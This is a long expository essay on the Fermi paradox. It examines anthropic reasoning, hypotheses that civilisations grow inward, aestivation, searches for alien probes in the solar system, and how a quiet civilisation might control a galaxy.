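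The estimate of how fast civilisations expand depends on whether we would have noticed their territory. Ivliev accepts that the model limits how many civilisations expand, but disputes the assumption that their territory would look different. Hanson and colleagues allow that the difference may be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, the speed could be lower, and astronomers might find long circular borders in the sky between changed and unchanged space.

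*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) challenges the basis of that model. Carter had based it on the observation that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared earlier, since nothing obvious held us back. If it usually takes far longer, the rare planets where it does evolve will tend to produce it late. He therefore concluded that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve in the time available.

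Mills and colleagues think the Earth's environment held us back. On their account, the surface was at first unsuitable for complex cells and animals, and each could appear only after the environment had changed enough. Humans arrived late because conditions became suitable for us late, and no step along the way had to be improbable. Events that seem to have happened only once are weaker evidence of improbability than they look. For instance, a trait can appear unique because every other lineage that had it died out.

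The record doesn't settle the dispute. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. They are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gaps are only two or three times as long as the shortest, roughly as Carter's model predicts. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this match and don't claim to have refuted the model. But slow changes in the environment could produce a similar spacing, and we have the history of only one planet.

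If they are right, a planet that lasts ten times as long does not have a million-fold advantage. We may not be early, and we would not need a deadline to explain when we appeared. Human-like life would also be more common than Carter thought, so the difficulty of evolution would be a weaker explanation for an empty universe. Kipping's calculation would still hold, because it assumes a constant spawn rate and does not depend on evolutionary steps.

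### What observers can infer from an empty neighbourhood

All these models share a selection effect. New civilisations evolve only where no front has arrived, so each finds its own neighbourhood empty. How much we can learn from seeing ours empty depends on how we reason about our place among observers.

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Suppose that group consists of civilisations that evolved on their own planets and haven't yet met anyone else. Compare two universes of a million galaxies, one 1 percent full and the other 99 percent full. In both, every member of the group finds no extraterrestrials on its home planet. Fact A, the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, is therefore equally certain in either universe and gives no reason to prefer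 the emptier one. Kipping agrees that SSA is of little help if our existence in an empty region is the only evidence.

A wider reference class changes this. If lineages fill galaxies with computers running vast numbers of minds, and those minds count as observers like us, then almost all observers in the fuller universe live inside a lineage's territory. Finding ourselves outside would be surprising, so Fact A would be strong evidence against that universe. Kipping avoids the issue by assuming filled regions contribute no observers to the reference class. That assumption is reasonable if probes merely sterilise planets, but much less obvious if galaxies are full of computers running minds.

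The distant sky provides evidence even with the narrow class. If visible lineages had filled half the universe at 0.5c, the sky would look empty from fewer than one in a hundred of the remaining empty places. At 0.99c, it would look empty from nearly all of them. An apparently empty sky is therefore strong evidence against slow, visible expansion but almost no evidence against very fast expansion.

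The *Self-Indication Assumption*, or SIA, gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Kipping supposes that observers arise at a rate proportional to λ, since a universe that produces more civilisations also produces more expansions. Only the empty share of the universe, 1 − f, can produce new ones. With the speed and the start time fixed, X equals kλ for some constant k, so the number of observers is proportional to

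λ(1 − f) = λ exp(−kλ)

The slope of this curve is exp(−kλ)(1 − kλ), which is zero when kλ = 1. The number of observers is therefore greatest at f = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. It falls on either side of this peak because fewer expansions mean fewer civilisations to begin with, and more expansions leave too little room for new ones.

The peak is broad. A universe that is only 10 percent full has about a quarter as many observers as one at the peak, and one that is 95 percent full has about 40 percent as many. The SIA counts strongly against a universe that is 0.01 percent full, but hardly distinguishes 40 percent full from 80 percent.

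The result also depends on tying the number of observers to the number of expansions. Suppose instead that civilisations arise at a rate r and a share q of them expand, so λ = qr. The number of observers is then proportional to r exp(−kqr), which is at most 1/(ekq). Cutting q by a factor of ten raises this maximum tenfold. The SIA therefore favours universes in which civilisations are common and very few of them expand. If q is small enough, the expanding civilisations would fill little space even if civilisations arose on every suitable planet, and the peak at 0.63 disappears.

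This weakens another of Kipping's arguments. He points out that the SIA alone predicts a crowded universe, yet we see no one. Something must therefore be suppressing observers, and expanding lineages could be the cause. He accepts that other mechanisms might work. One is that civilisations are common but stay at home and are hard to detect, which would explain why we see no one without any suppression.

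According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA, while Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord later used SIA. Hanson's puzzle about our early date needs something like SSA, because it treats us as a random draw from all civilisations that will ever exist.

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden 2019) applies SIA to a detailed history of planet formation. If probes travel at 0.8c, civilisations from about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets could have reached the Milky Way by now. If each such planet has a chance p of producing an intergalactic civilisation, the chance that none has reached us is (1 − p)ᴺ, or nearly exp(−Np), where N is the number of planets. SIA multiplies this by a factor that is proportional to p over the range that matters. The product p exp(−Np) has the same form as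 Kipping's and peaks at p = 1/N, or 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. Finnveden's simulation, which starts from a very broad range of guesses about how often life arises, gives a peak at 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Those starting guesses have almost no effect on the result, as long as they give life a reasonable chance of being common.

Finnveden then simulated the future. On average, when probes from Earth arrived, other civilisations would already have colonised 95 percent of the space the probes could reach. If we never sent probes, other civilisations would eventually take roughly two-thirds of the remaining 5 percent. This share stayed between about 50 and 80 percent under different assumptions about speed and planet formation.

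The estimate leaves out universes in which almost nobody expands, since Finnveden assumes that at least one civilisation in 10,000 eventually sends probes to other galaxies. Finnveden makes this assumption because he wants to know which choices matter most, and our choices have little effect on the distant future if no one can expand. The 95 percent is therefore an estimate of what we would find if expansion is feasible. The SIA itself gives a great deal of weight to the excluded universes, where civilisations are common and hardly any of them ever expand.

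## Growth inward: intelligence that uses little matter and space

If civilisations are common but hardly any expand, one suggested explanation is that intelligence advances by becoming denser instead of larger. A mature civilisation might then do an enormous amount of thinking in a small volume and have little use for the rest of the galaxy.

### The transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart takes this idea furthest. His 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis* argues that every sufficiently advanced civilisation withdraws into "inner space", a world of ever smaller and denser structures, and eventually into something like a black hole.

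According to Centauri Dreams, the argument starts from a trend Smart calls STEM compression, in which technology keeps doing more with less space, time, energy and matter. Computing fits this trend well. Seth Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that in fifty years the density of bits in computers rose from about one per square centimetre to one per square micron, a factor of 100 million.

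Smart next assumes that denser systems think faster because their signals travel shorter distances. If civilisations keep pursuing this advantage, they end up at black holes, the densest objects that physics allows. Smart suggests that black holes may be ideal for computing, harvesting energy and merging with other civilisations. Time passes more slowly near a black hole, so its residents would see the outside universe change faster. But their computers would also run slowly compared with computers outside, which works against the speed advantage they went there for.

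Under the last premise, this is the fate of every civilisation. Smart compares the universe to a growing organism, where most details vary but a few outcomes are predictable, as with identical twins. He would consider a civilisation that stayed in ordinary space a developmental failure, and he expects such failures to be very rare. Smart (2021) is a little more cautious in *the goodness of the universe*, writing only that advanced intelligence "may be" fated to go inward.

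If the hypothesis is right, a young civilisation's stray radio signals should stop when it turns inward, and planets with signs of life should be scarce in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the oldest civilisations would already have turned inward. Astronomers have confirmed only one inhabited planet, Earth, and would need a large sample to test either prediction.

### What signal delay rules out

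The delay argument is easiest to see in numbers:

| Distance | One-way signal time | Round trips per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 metre | 3.3 nanoseconds | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Earth to Sun | 8.3 minutes | 32,000 |
| Across a 30-kelvin Dyson sphere around the Sun | 47 hours | 93 |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | One every 200,000 years |

A unified mind has to be either small or very slow, because signals take time to cross it. Suppose a galaxy-wide mind needed a signal to cross the galaxy and return for each step that takes a human brain a tenth of a second. In ten billion years it would complete 50,000 steps, as many as a human brain completes in less than an hour and a half.

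Signal delay also creates a trade-off between density and energy efficiency. Signals would cross a 3,000-kelvin sphere around the Sun in 17 seconds, compared with 47 hours for a larger, colder one, but at the Landauer limit the hotter sphere could erase only a hundredth as many bits per second.

None of this prevents a civilisation from having many minds. A galaxy could hold 100 billion separate, compact, fast minds that exchanged occasional messages or none. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury suggest that beyond some level of complexity, separating an intelligent part from the whole becomes very hard. They call this speculative, and it would rule out such a galaxy only if it were true of every kind of advanced mind. A mind that could copy itself onto a probe would avoid the problem.

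### How much a kilogram could compute

Lloyd asked how powerful a one-kilogram computer could be if physics were the only limit. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with energy E to change from one distinguishable state to another, so a computer can perform at most

2E/πħ operations per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Using all the energy in a kilogram of matter, E = mc², gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Spreading the energy over more components makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged.

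The amount of memory a computer can hold depends on how many different states its matter can take. For a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre, Lloyd estimates a limit of about 2 × 10³¹ bits. To reach it, the computer would have to turn all its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin, a state he compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

Black holes enter when the builders try to reduce signal delay. In the one-litre computer, a signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to change. It can therefore do a vast number of things in parallel, but it is much less suited to a long calculation in which each step depends on the last. Squeezing it shortens the delay, and the limit of squeezing is a black hole:

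| | One-litre computer | Black hole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radius | About 5 cm | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ m |
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Memory | 2 × 10³¹ bits | 4 × 10¹⁶ bits |
| Crossing time divided by time to change a bit | 10¹⁰ | About 0.2 |

Compressing a one-kilogram computer into a black hole would make it better at step-by-step calculation, but would not increase its operations per second and would remove nearly all its memory. The black hole would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity also limits the accuracy of clocks, which lowers the black hole's maximum to about 10⁴⁷ operations per second.

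Heat is a problem long before that point. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, Lloyd's one-litre computer would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to get rid of its errors. That is slightly more than the Sun's output, so density alone doesn't make a computer hard to see.

A more plausible machine would store one bit on each atomic nucleus and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, each kilogram would need 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The machine would have to be almost completely reversible, or run much more slowly.

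### Computers made from black holes

In *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, Dvali and Osmanov (2023) expect every sufficiently advanced civilisation to compute with black holes, because nothing of the same size can store more information. The comparison ignores mass. A black hole as wide as Lloyd's one-litre computer could hold about 4 × 10⁶⁷ bits but would weigh more than five Earths.

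Retrieving information from a large black hole takes a long time, so Dvali and Osmanov predict that civilisations would make many microscopic ones. Black holes give off particles, called *Hawking radiation*, as they evaporate. This radiation is hotter when the black hole has less mass, so microscopic ones would be hot. Their radiation would include neutrinos and light even if the builders were made of unknown particles that affect us only through gravity.

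Dvali and Osmanov compared this emission with the sensitivity of IceCube, a neutrino observatory in the Antarctic ice, and with the neutrinos it has recorded at about 40 trillion electronvolts. They conclude that IceCube could detect such civilisations if there were between 2,500 and 42,000 of them, or between 2 million and 140 million. But natural sources also produce high-energy neutrinos, so detecting neutrinos at the right energy wouldn't show that they came from a computer.

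The scheme would use a lot of matter. A black hole that emits particles of that energy weighs roughly 1,000 tonnes and evaporates in less than a second. Keeping one running would take more than 1,000 tonnes of new mass every second, and nearly all of it would leave as radiation, at about 10²³ watts. It is also unclear whether anyone could program a black hole. Lloyd says the answer will have to wait for a theory of quantum gravity.

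### City-states and the cold outer galaxy

A civilisation could stay compact without going near a black hole. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) compares an "empire-state", which keeps settling new stars, with a "city-state", which stays in or near its home system and concentrates on using its resources better. He accepts that both models are oversimplified but thinks the city-state is much closer to what advanced civilisations would do.

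He argues mainly that the urge to fill new territory and leave many offspring comes from natural selection, so he expects digital minds to lose it. But selection would still act on digital minds that copied themselves imperfectly. He adds that conquest would take a lot of resources, that colonisation would ruin alien ecosystems, and that a government could turn a large colonial fleet against its own citizens. These concerns wouldn't deter everyone.

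Ćirković also argues that a civilisation needn't leave when its star dies, because the gravity of the star's remnant offers at least ten times as much energy as fusion. That energy comparison holds for neutron stars and black holes, but most stars, including the Sun, end as white dwarfs. According to the figures in *Power Density as a Universal Biosignature* (Vidal and Kadian, 2026), matter falling onto a white dwarf releases only about 0.02 percent of its mass as energy, compared with 0.7 percent for fusion.

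He acknowledges that history is the weakest part of the case. He counts at most two dozen empires against countless city-states. But Macedon and then Rome took over the Greek city-states, so even if expansionists are rare, one can end up with most of the territory.

Ćirković expects a city-state to be nearly invisible because an efficient civilisation wastes no light, just as a well-designed street lamp doesn't light up the sky. But he also assumes that it uses all the energy resources of its planetary system. That energy would still leave as waste heat, so a city-state could look like a Dyson sphere. It would be easy to miss in a distant galaxy, because whole-galaxy searches can't detect Dyson spheres if only one ordinary star in a thousand has one.

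In their earlier paper, Ćirković and Bradbury proposed that such civilisations move to the edge of the galaxy. Cold computers use less energy to erase each bit, and the outer galaxy has less starlight to warm them and fewer exploding stars. A small civilisation could travel slowly, as stored information, and make up for the resources used on the journey by computing more efficiently. The thinning supply of matter would limit how far out it went. A civilisation could also stay put and wait for the universe to cool, an idea known as aestivation.

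The gain from moving looks much smaller than they suggest. By their figures for starlight and the microwave background near the Sun, a large black object drifting between the stars would already settle at about 3.5 kelvin. The microwave background is at 2.7 kelvin, so leaving the galaxy would allow less than 30 percent more erasures per joule. Moving also wouldn't stop a computer that runs on a star's light from heating itself.

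Ćirković and Bradbury propose looking for engineering at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies, which are hard to observe. Smart's hypothesis, also a theory of compact intelligence, implies looking in the inner galaxy instead.

The argument is also partly circular. It assumes that engineering on scales much larger than a planetary system will always be difficult and expensive. The main evidence for this assumption is that nobody has seen such engineering in other galaxies, so the assumption can't also be used to explain why nobody has seen it.

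### Stars that feed on stars

The philosopher Clément Vidal suggests that astronomers may already have seen dense civilisations without recognising them. In some pairs of stars, a white dwarf, neutron star or black hole pulls gas from its companion. Vidal calls the dense object a possible *stellivore*, a living system or civilisation that feeds on a star.

Vidal and Kadian tested one part of this idea by calculating power density, the energy that passes through each kilogram per second:

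power density = ηṀc²/M

Here M is the mass of the dense object, Ṁ is the rate at which it takes in gas and η is the share of the gas's mass that becomes energy. These are their averages, with some everyday comparisons:

| System | Watts per kilogram |
| --- | --- |
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| 130 white dwarfs | 0.14 |
| 30 neutron stars | 0.32 |
| 19 black holes of stellar mass | 0.41 |
| 16 supermassive black holes | 0.48 |
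| Human body | 2 |
| Candle | 100 |

The white-dwarf figure assumes that the incoming gas undergoes fusion. Counting only the energy of its fall gives 0.005.

Power density alone can't distinguish life from other things, because supermassive black holes score as high as the candidates and a candle scores far higher. "Nova-like" white dwarfs also score high, but Vidal and Kadian exclude them because they feed continuously. Vidal and Kadian accept that high power density is necessary but not sufficient for life, so they look for other signs of it. Some candidates start and stop feeding, store fuel between bursts or keep a steady temperature.

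A geyser also stores energy and releases it in bursts. Vidal and Kadian reply that a geyser doesn't transform energy and that it erupts more predictably. But a geyser turns heat into motion, and a complicated natural system can easily be irregular. The most serious problem for their theory about advanced intelligence is that they find no sign of information processing, apart from the precise timing of rapidly spinning neutron stars.

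The idea makes testable predictions. At the average feeding rate of the white dwarfs, a companion with half the Sun's mass would last about 90 million years, after which the stellivore would need another star. Vidal therefore predicts that fast-moving pairs should head towards nearby stars. In 2023 he and three colleagues used data from the Gaia satellite to look for goal-directed motion in spider pulsars, neutron stars that are eroding their companions. Vidal and Kadian call the observations consistent with energy-seeking, but they don't come close to ruling out natural motion.

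Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) predicts black holes of less than three solar masses and fewer feeding pairs in younger galaxies. Neither would be strong evidence, because two merging neutron stars could form such a black hole and young galaxies have had less time to produce white dwarfs.

### Why a dense civilisation might still spread

Greater density makes each kilogram more useful, but it gives a civilisation no reason to leave other matter unused. By Lloyd's formula, two kilograms can perform twice as many operations as one. A civilisation that computes with black holes has an even stronger incentive to collect matter, because doubling a black hole's mass quadruples its memory.

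Our own history supports this, since chips have become far denser and the industry has also made far more of them. Ivliev reports that the planned Texas chip plant is meant to produce a terawatt of computing capacity a year, about fifty times the world's output of AI chips when the project was announced.

The trend towards smaller components may also stop. Lloyd calls Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Shrinking from a centimetre to the size of an atom is a reduction by a factor of 10⁸, and reaching the size of a one-kilogram black hole would take a further factor of about 10¹⁷, which Lloyd says no known technology could achieve. If progress ends near the scale of atoms, a civilisation that wants more memory will need more matter.

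Every lineage would also have to turn inward for the theory to explain the silence, so it risks the monocultural fallacy. Smart compares civilisations to embryos to argue that exceptions would be rare. But an embryo that fails to develop usually leaves no descendants, whereas a civilisation that failed to turn inward could fill a galaxy with them. Even a civilisation that did turn inward would have to do so before launching its first self-copying probe, because the probes could keep spreading without it.

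Ćirković answers that efficient city-states might restrain would-be empire-builders, an idea he takes from the writer Parkinson. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), his later review, presents this as a separate reason why city-states would predominate. This argument would allow for exceptions, but only if the city-states could find and stop an expansionist anywhere in the galaxy.

Ćirković expects city-states to monitor the galaxy closely, with large telescopes and a network of tiny interstellar probes. Ivliev estimates that a civilisation could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years by launching one a year for 10,000 years. A city-state might therefore harvest only its own star and still have machines at every other star in the galaxy.

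## Waiting and quiet presence: control without visible conversion

If machines stationed at every star could stop anyone else from settling or mining there, their makers would *control* the galaxy, in the sense of deciding what happens in it, while leaving its light and nearly all its matter alone. Control therefore doesn't require harvesting or converting a galaxy, and reaching every star doesn't guarantee control, because the probes might be too weak to stop a rival.

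A dominant lineage may not fill its territory. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) simulates competing civilisations in a video-game engine. Even the largest civilisations left wide gaps between their colonies, and small civilisations survived in the gaps. The simulation's rules are invented, so this is only an illustration. A dominant civilisation that can't prevent others from growing in the gaps also doesn't fully control its territory.

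A lineage might want control without harvesting if it fears rivals more than it needs energy, or if it expects the energy to be worth more later.

### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that early civilisations expanded, secured their resources and then began to aestivate (the summer equivalent of hibernating) until the universe cools. We would see nothing because the expansion was brief and the dormant civilisations use hardly any energy.

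The argument starts from the Landauer limit, which lets a colder computer erase more bits with each joule. The coldest widely available place to put waste heat is the microwave background, now at 2.7 kelvin. As the expansion of the universe accelerates, this temperature falls roughly as

T(t) = T₀ e^(−Ht)

where T₀ is the present temperature and H is the expansion rate. The fall eventually stops because an accelerating universe has a horizon, which gives off extremely faint radiation of its own at about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues expect the background to reach that temperature in 1.4 trillion years. The claimed gain is the ratio of the two temperatures:

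2.7 / (2.67 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 10³⁰

At that rate, converting the Earth's mass to energy in the far future would power more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would today.

A computer running at a useful speed could not get the full gain, because its waste heat would keep it warmer than its surroundings. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation 326 million light-years across that lives off the mass of a supercluster, a very large group of galaxies. The last column compares the civilisation's running temperature with today's background temperature of 2.7 kelvin.

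| Running temperature | Power | Gain over computing today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 360,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 270 million |
| About 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10⁻⁷⁵ W | 10³⁰ |

In the last row, the civilisation would have to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after erasing each bit to shed the heat. Sandberg and colleagues call the middle row more realistic. A gain of 270 million would still be worth a long sleep, but is a tiny fraction of the advertised figure. The civilisation in the middle row would use about as much power as a large power station produces, and its supply would last 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, by which time the protons in ordinary matter may have decayed.

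Sleepers wouldn't notice the wait, so impatience need not deter them, but they could still lose everything to an accident or a rival. Waiting 1.4 trillion years for a gain of 10³⁰ is better on average than not waiting only if the yearly chance of such a loss is below about one in 20 billion. For the 270-billion-year wait in the middle row, the limit is about one in 14 billion. Backups could protect against independent accidents, but not against a rival who wanted the whole territory, so the sleepers would need machines to guard it. They would also need enough agreement among themselves that nobody woke early and took the others' share.

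In the interview *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg gave the hypothesis about a 10 percent chance of explaining the silence, and added that he might be fond of it because he came up with it.

### The objection from present-day heat sinks

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) make the strongest criticism in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, which is that the calculation assumes a computer must put all its waste entropy into the microwave background. Waste entropy is the disorder a computer removes from its memory when it erases a bit. Today's universe has many other places to put this entropy, because hot and cold bodies have not yet reached the same temperature.

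What a civilisation spends when it erases bits is *negentropy*, the amount of extra entropy a system could still absorb without gaining energy. If a system has entropy S and could hold at most S_max at its present energy, it can pay for

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2) erasures

The background temperature doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose one kilogram of water is at 80°C and another is at 20°C. An ideal engine running between them until both reached 50°C could power the erasure of nearly 4 × 10²⁴ bits, with the entropy going into the cooler water. The number would be the same in a trillion years if the water stayed insulated.

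Waiting lets a civilisation compute more only once everything it owns has reached one temperature. It can then exploit only the temperature difference between its matter and the cooling background. If it uses each small difference as soon as it appears, it gets almost nothing, because halving the size of the steps doubles their number but cuts the yield of each to a quarter. If it waits and uses the whole difference once the background has cooled to a temperature T, the number of bits it can erase grows in proportion to 1/T.

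Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, the civilisation could build an insulated box from inert matter, trap some background radiation inside and store entropy in it. Because the civilisation would still control that entropy, it would give up no later advantage. It could repeat this until it ran out of matter. They conclude that a civilisation has no reason to sleep until it has taken over and used up everything within reach, and that the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to seize even inert matter.

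Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarised his argument fairly, but he and his co-authors don't seem to have published a reply. In their original paper, they did mention that a civilisation could use ordered matter instead of energy to erase information. They thought that making such a store would usually take work, but they didn't address the large natural temperature differences that already exist.

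The objection seems right about the thermodynamics, and it removes the general case for doing nothing now. How much it matters in practice is less clear. Bennett and colleagues leave open how well anyone could insulate matter for trillions of years, and their model ignores many of the ways the real background changes as space expands. Local heat sinks also fill up quickly. Warming all of Jupiter by 100 degrees would absorb the Sun's output for only two or three months. A civilisation that used a whole star's light would soon have to radiate its waste heat into space, where it can't control the entropy and loses any benefit from waiting. A patient civilisation therefore still has a reason to avoid running computers on starlight at full power, but no reason to let the starlight escape.

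### Why sleepers should put out the stars

A star radiates away energy that the sleepers could use much more efficiently later. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses only about 0.07 percent of its mass this way over its lifetime. They argue that this loss is negligible if the sleepers can turn any kind of matter completely into energy. If they can get energy only from fusion, which releases at most about 0.8 percent of hydrogen's mass as energy, the loss is closer to a tenth of their supply.

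Even in the first case, taking a star apart makes sense only if it saves more energy than it uses. The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years. Taking it apart would use at least 30 million years of its present output, so a perfectly efficient civilisation would save more than 150 times the energy it used. At the less efficient estimate of 3 billion years, it would still save more than it used. Sleepers who want as much energy as possible should therefore put out their stars before going to sleep, unless the long operation would expose them to some greater danger.

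They could also remove some of the gas from stars instead of dismantling them. Scoggins and Kipping calculate that this could turn a Sun-like star into a red dwarf with a tenth of the Sun's mass. Such a star gives off roughly a thousandth of the Sun's light and lasts for trillions of years. Using the removed gas as fuel later could extend the total to about 50 trillion years. In Harry's scheme, 1 percent of the Sun's output is enough to remove 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year. At that efficiency, reducing the Sun to a tenth of its mass would take at least as much energy as it would emit in 360 million years at its present output.

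A galaxy treated like this would become very faint and red, but its gravity would stay the same. Waste-heat searches could miss it, since there would be little starlight left to turn into heat. James Annis's comparison of brightness with rotation speed would be a better test, but it covered only 163 galaxies. We can tell from the night sky that nobody has put out most of the Milky Way's stars.

Sleepers might also want to prevent very massive stars from forming, because these collapse into black holes and lock up about 2.5 percent of the material that forms stars. Adding dust to gas clouds would make them break up into smaller stars. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this would take about three Earth masses of dust a year in a galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year. The galaxy would then have a shortage of bright blue stars, which we see in large numbers in many galaxies. Sandberg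 later suggested that sleepers might not bother, because the universe will soon be making few such stars anyway.

A civilisation that wants its resources in one place must act sooner, because the expansion of space is carrying other galaxies out of reach. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) considers a civilisation that collects usable stars and moves them at up to a tenth of the speed of light. In 30 billion years, it could have several thousand times as much starlight in our local group of galaxies as it would otherwise have. Sandberg and colleagues expect such projects to be very visible. Since we see no sign of any, they infer that any sleepers near us either care only about their own galaxy or cluster, or don't mind if parts of their civilisation lose contact for ever.

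### Small probes that use little

A lineage could stay quiet without sleeping if it had little use for most of the galaxy. Ivliev expects this of civilisations whose AI systems can run a self-extending industry in space. Such civilisations would send out archives, observatories and backups.

Each of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes needs 4.5 × 10¹³ joules to travel at 0.01c, so sending one to each of 100 billion stars would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about a hundredth of a second. At that speed, a probe that never stopped would cross the galactic disc in 10 million years, and he takes this as the time needed to fill the region within reach.

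Each successful probe would make only two or three others, and Ivliev expects between a million and a billion probes in total after a few million years. The probes would hibernate for long periods and avoid living worlds. Their makers would also keep the power to shut them down, but an order to a probe 50,000 light-years away would take 50,000 years to arrive, so in practice the limits would have to be part of each probe's instructions. The assumed probe mass is also optimistic. Borgue and Hein's 70-kilogram design, which relies on near-term technology, could copy only about two-thirds of itself.

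A galaxy full of such probes would still look natural, but Ivliev accepts that if even one old civilisation of this kind had arisen within reach, we should expect some of its artefacts in or near the solar system. Since we have found none, he thinks no such civilisation arose within reach, which he considers simpler than supposing that every civilisation hides or holds back. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly people have searched.

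### How much of the solar system astronomers have searched

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, worked out what past searches can tell us about probes 1 to 10 metres across. Suppose there was an even chance at the start that a region contained a probe, and that astronomers have examined a share s of it in enough detail to notice one. If they have found nothing, the chance that the region is empty is

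1 / (2 − s)

Applied to their estimates of s, the formula gives:

| Region | Share searched in enough detail | Chance that it contains no probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 70 to 100 percent | 77 to 100 percent |
| Moon | At most 50 percent | At most 67 percent |
| Mars | At most 10 percent | At most 53 percent |
| Asteroid belt and beyond | At most 0.1 percent | At most 50.03 percent |

For most of the solar system, the searches had barely changed the odds that artefacts are present. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) still called their prevalence there "very poorly constrained". It notes that many current and planned missions could tighten the constraints at no extra cost.

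Ivliev's probes would be harder to find than the ones in the table. Ten kilograms of material as dense as water would form a cube about 22 centimetres wide. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter photographs the Moon at a resolution of half a metre at best, so even a complete set of its images could miss every such probe. Larger probes could escape notice too, because in these images a 10-metre satellite looks much like a 10-metre boulder. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu suggest looking for unusual temperatures or minerals instead.

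The number of probes also matters. If n probes are scattered at random across a region, searching a fraction s of it will miss all of them with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Searching a thousandth of the region would miss a single probe 99.9 percent of the time, but if there were 10,000 probes, it would miss them all less than once in 20,000 tries. The fact that no probes have been found is therefore fairly good evidence against large numbers of metre-sized probes in the open, but very weak evidence against a few small or buried ones.

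Ellery gives reasons to expect that self-copying probes would be hard to detect. Their mining would leave traces on asteroids that are difficult to tell from the effects of natural processes. The Moon would make an ideal manufacturing base, and a probe might have buried artefacts there along with material from asteroids. Photographs of the surface would not reveal them.

Astronomers have begun to propose cheaper searches. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, recommend checking photographs of the sky taken before Sputnik's launch in 1957, when there were no human satellites, for flashes from shiny objects. They also suggest looking for orbiting objects whose metal has reddened after long exposure to space, and searching the Earth's shadow, where satellites and debris can't reflect direct sunlight. *Micron-Scale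 Technosignatures* proposes sifting lunar soil for microscopic artificial particles, which could be there even if no intact probe is.

Vidal and colleagues note that a star passes within a light-year of the Sun about once every 100,000 years, or some 45,000 times since the solar system formed. A slow lineage could have crossed during one of these passages, so they suggest concentrating the search of the geological record on layers from those dates.

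*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) argues that either technological civilisations have been very rare throughout the galaxy's history, or they are deliberately hiding from us, an idea known as the *zoo hypothesis*. Its reason is that life on Earth has evolved for billions of years without any obvious interference. But these two options leave out a small probe that stopped working a billion years ago, which would be neither hiding nor interfering. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu note that a more thorough search can test the idea that probes are merely hard to find, but no search could rule out a civilisation able to hide anything it likes.

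### Could a quiet owner keep control?

An owner that harvests almost nothing has far less power available than a rival with a Dyson sphere. To stay quiet, it would have to stop most rivals before they built one.

A civilisation controlling a galaxy this way would have to stop rivals quickly and locally. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a rival's collector swarm could double every eight months and enclose its star within about 37 years. Reinforcements travelling at 0.1c from 10 light-years away would take 100 years, so the controlling civilisation would need a guard in every system where a rival might arise. An early strike would take too little energy for astronomers in another galaxy to notice. A rock a kilometre wide moving at 20 kilometres a second carries about 3 × 10²⁰ joules, less than the Sun gives off in a millionth of a second.

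If a rival did manage to harvest its star and launch probes, guards elsewhere could respond by building swarms of their own. They would see the launch before the probes arrived. If the probes travel at speed v from a distance d, the warning time is d/v − d/c. The table shows how far away a guard must be to finish a full swarm in time, starting from one square kilometre of collectors:

| Speed of the rival's probes | If swarms double every 8 months | If swarms double every 5 years |
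| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1c | 4 light-years | 31 light-years |
| 0.5c | 37 light-years | 275 light-years |
| 0.8c | 150 light-years | 1,100 light-years |
| 0.99c | 3,700 light-years | 27,000 light-years |

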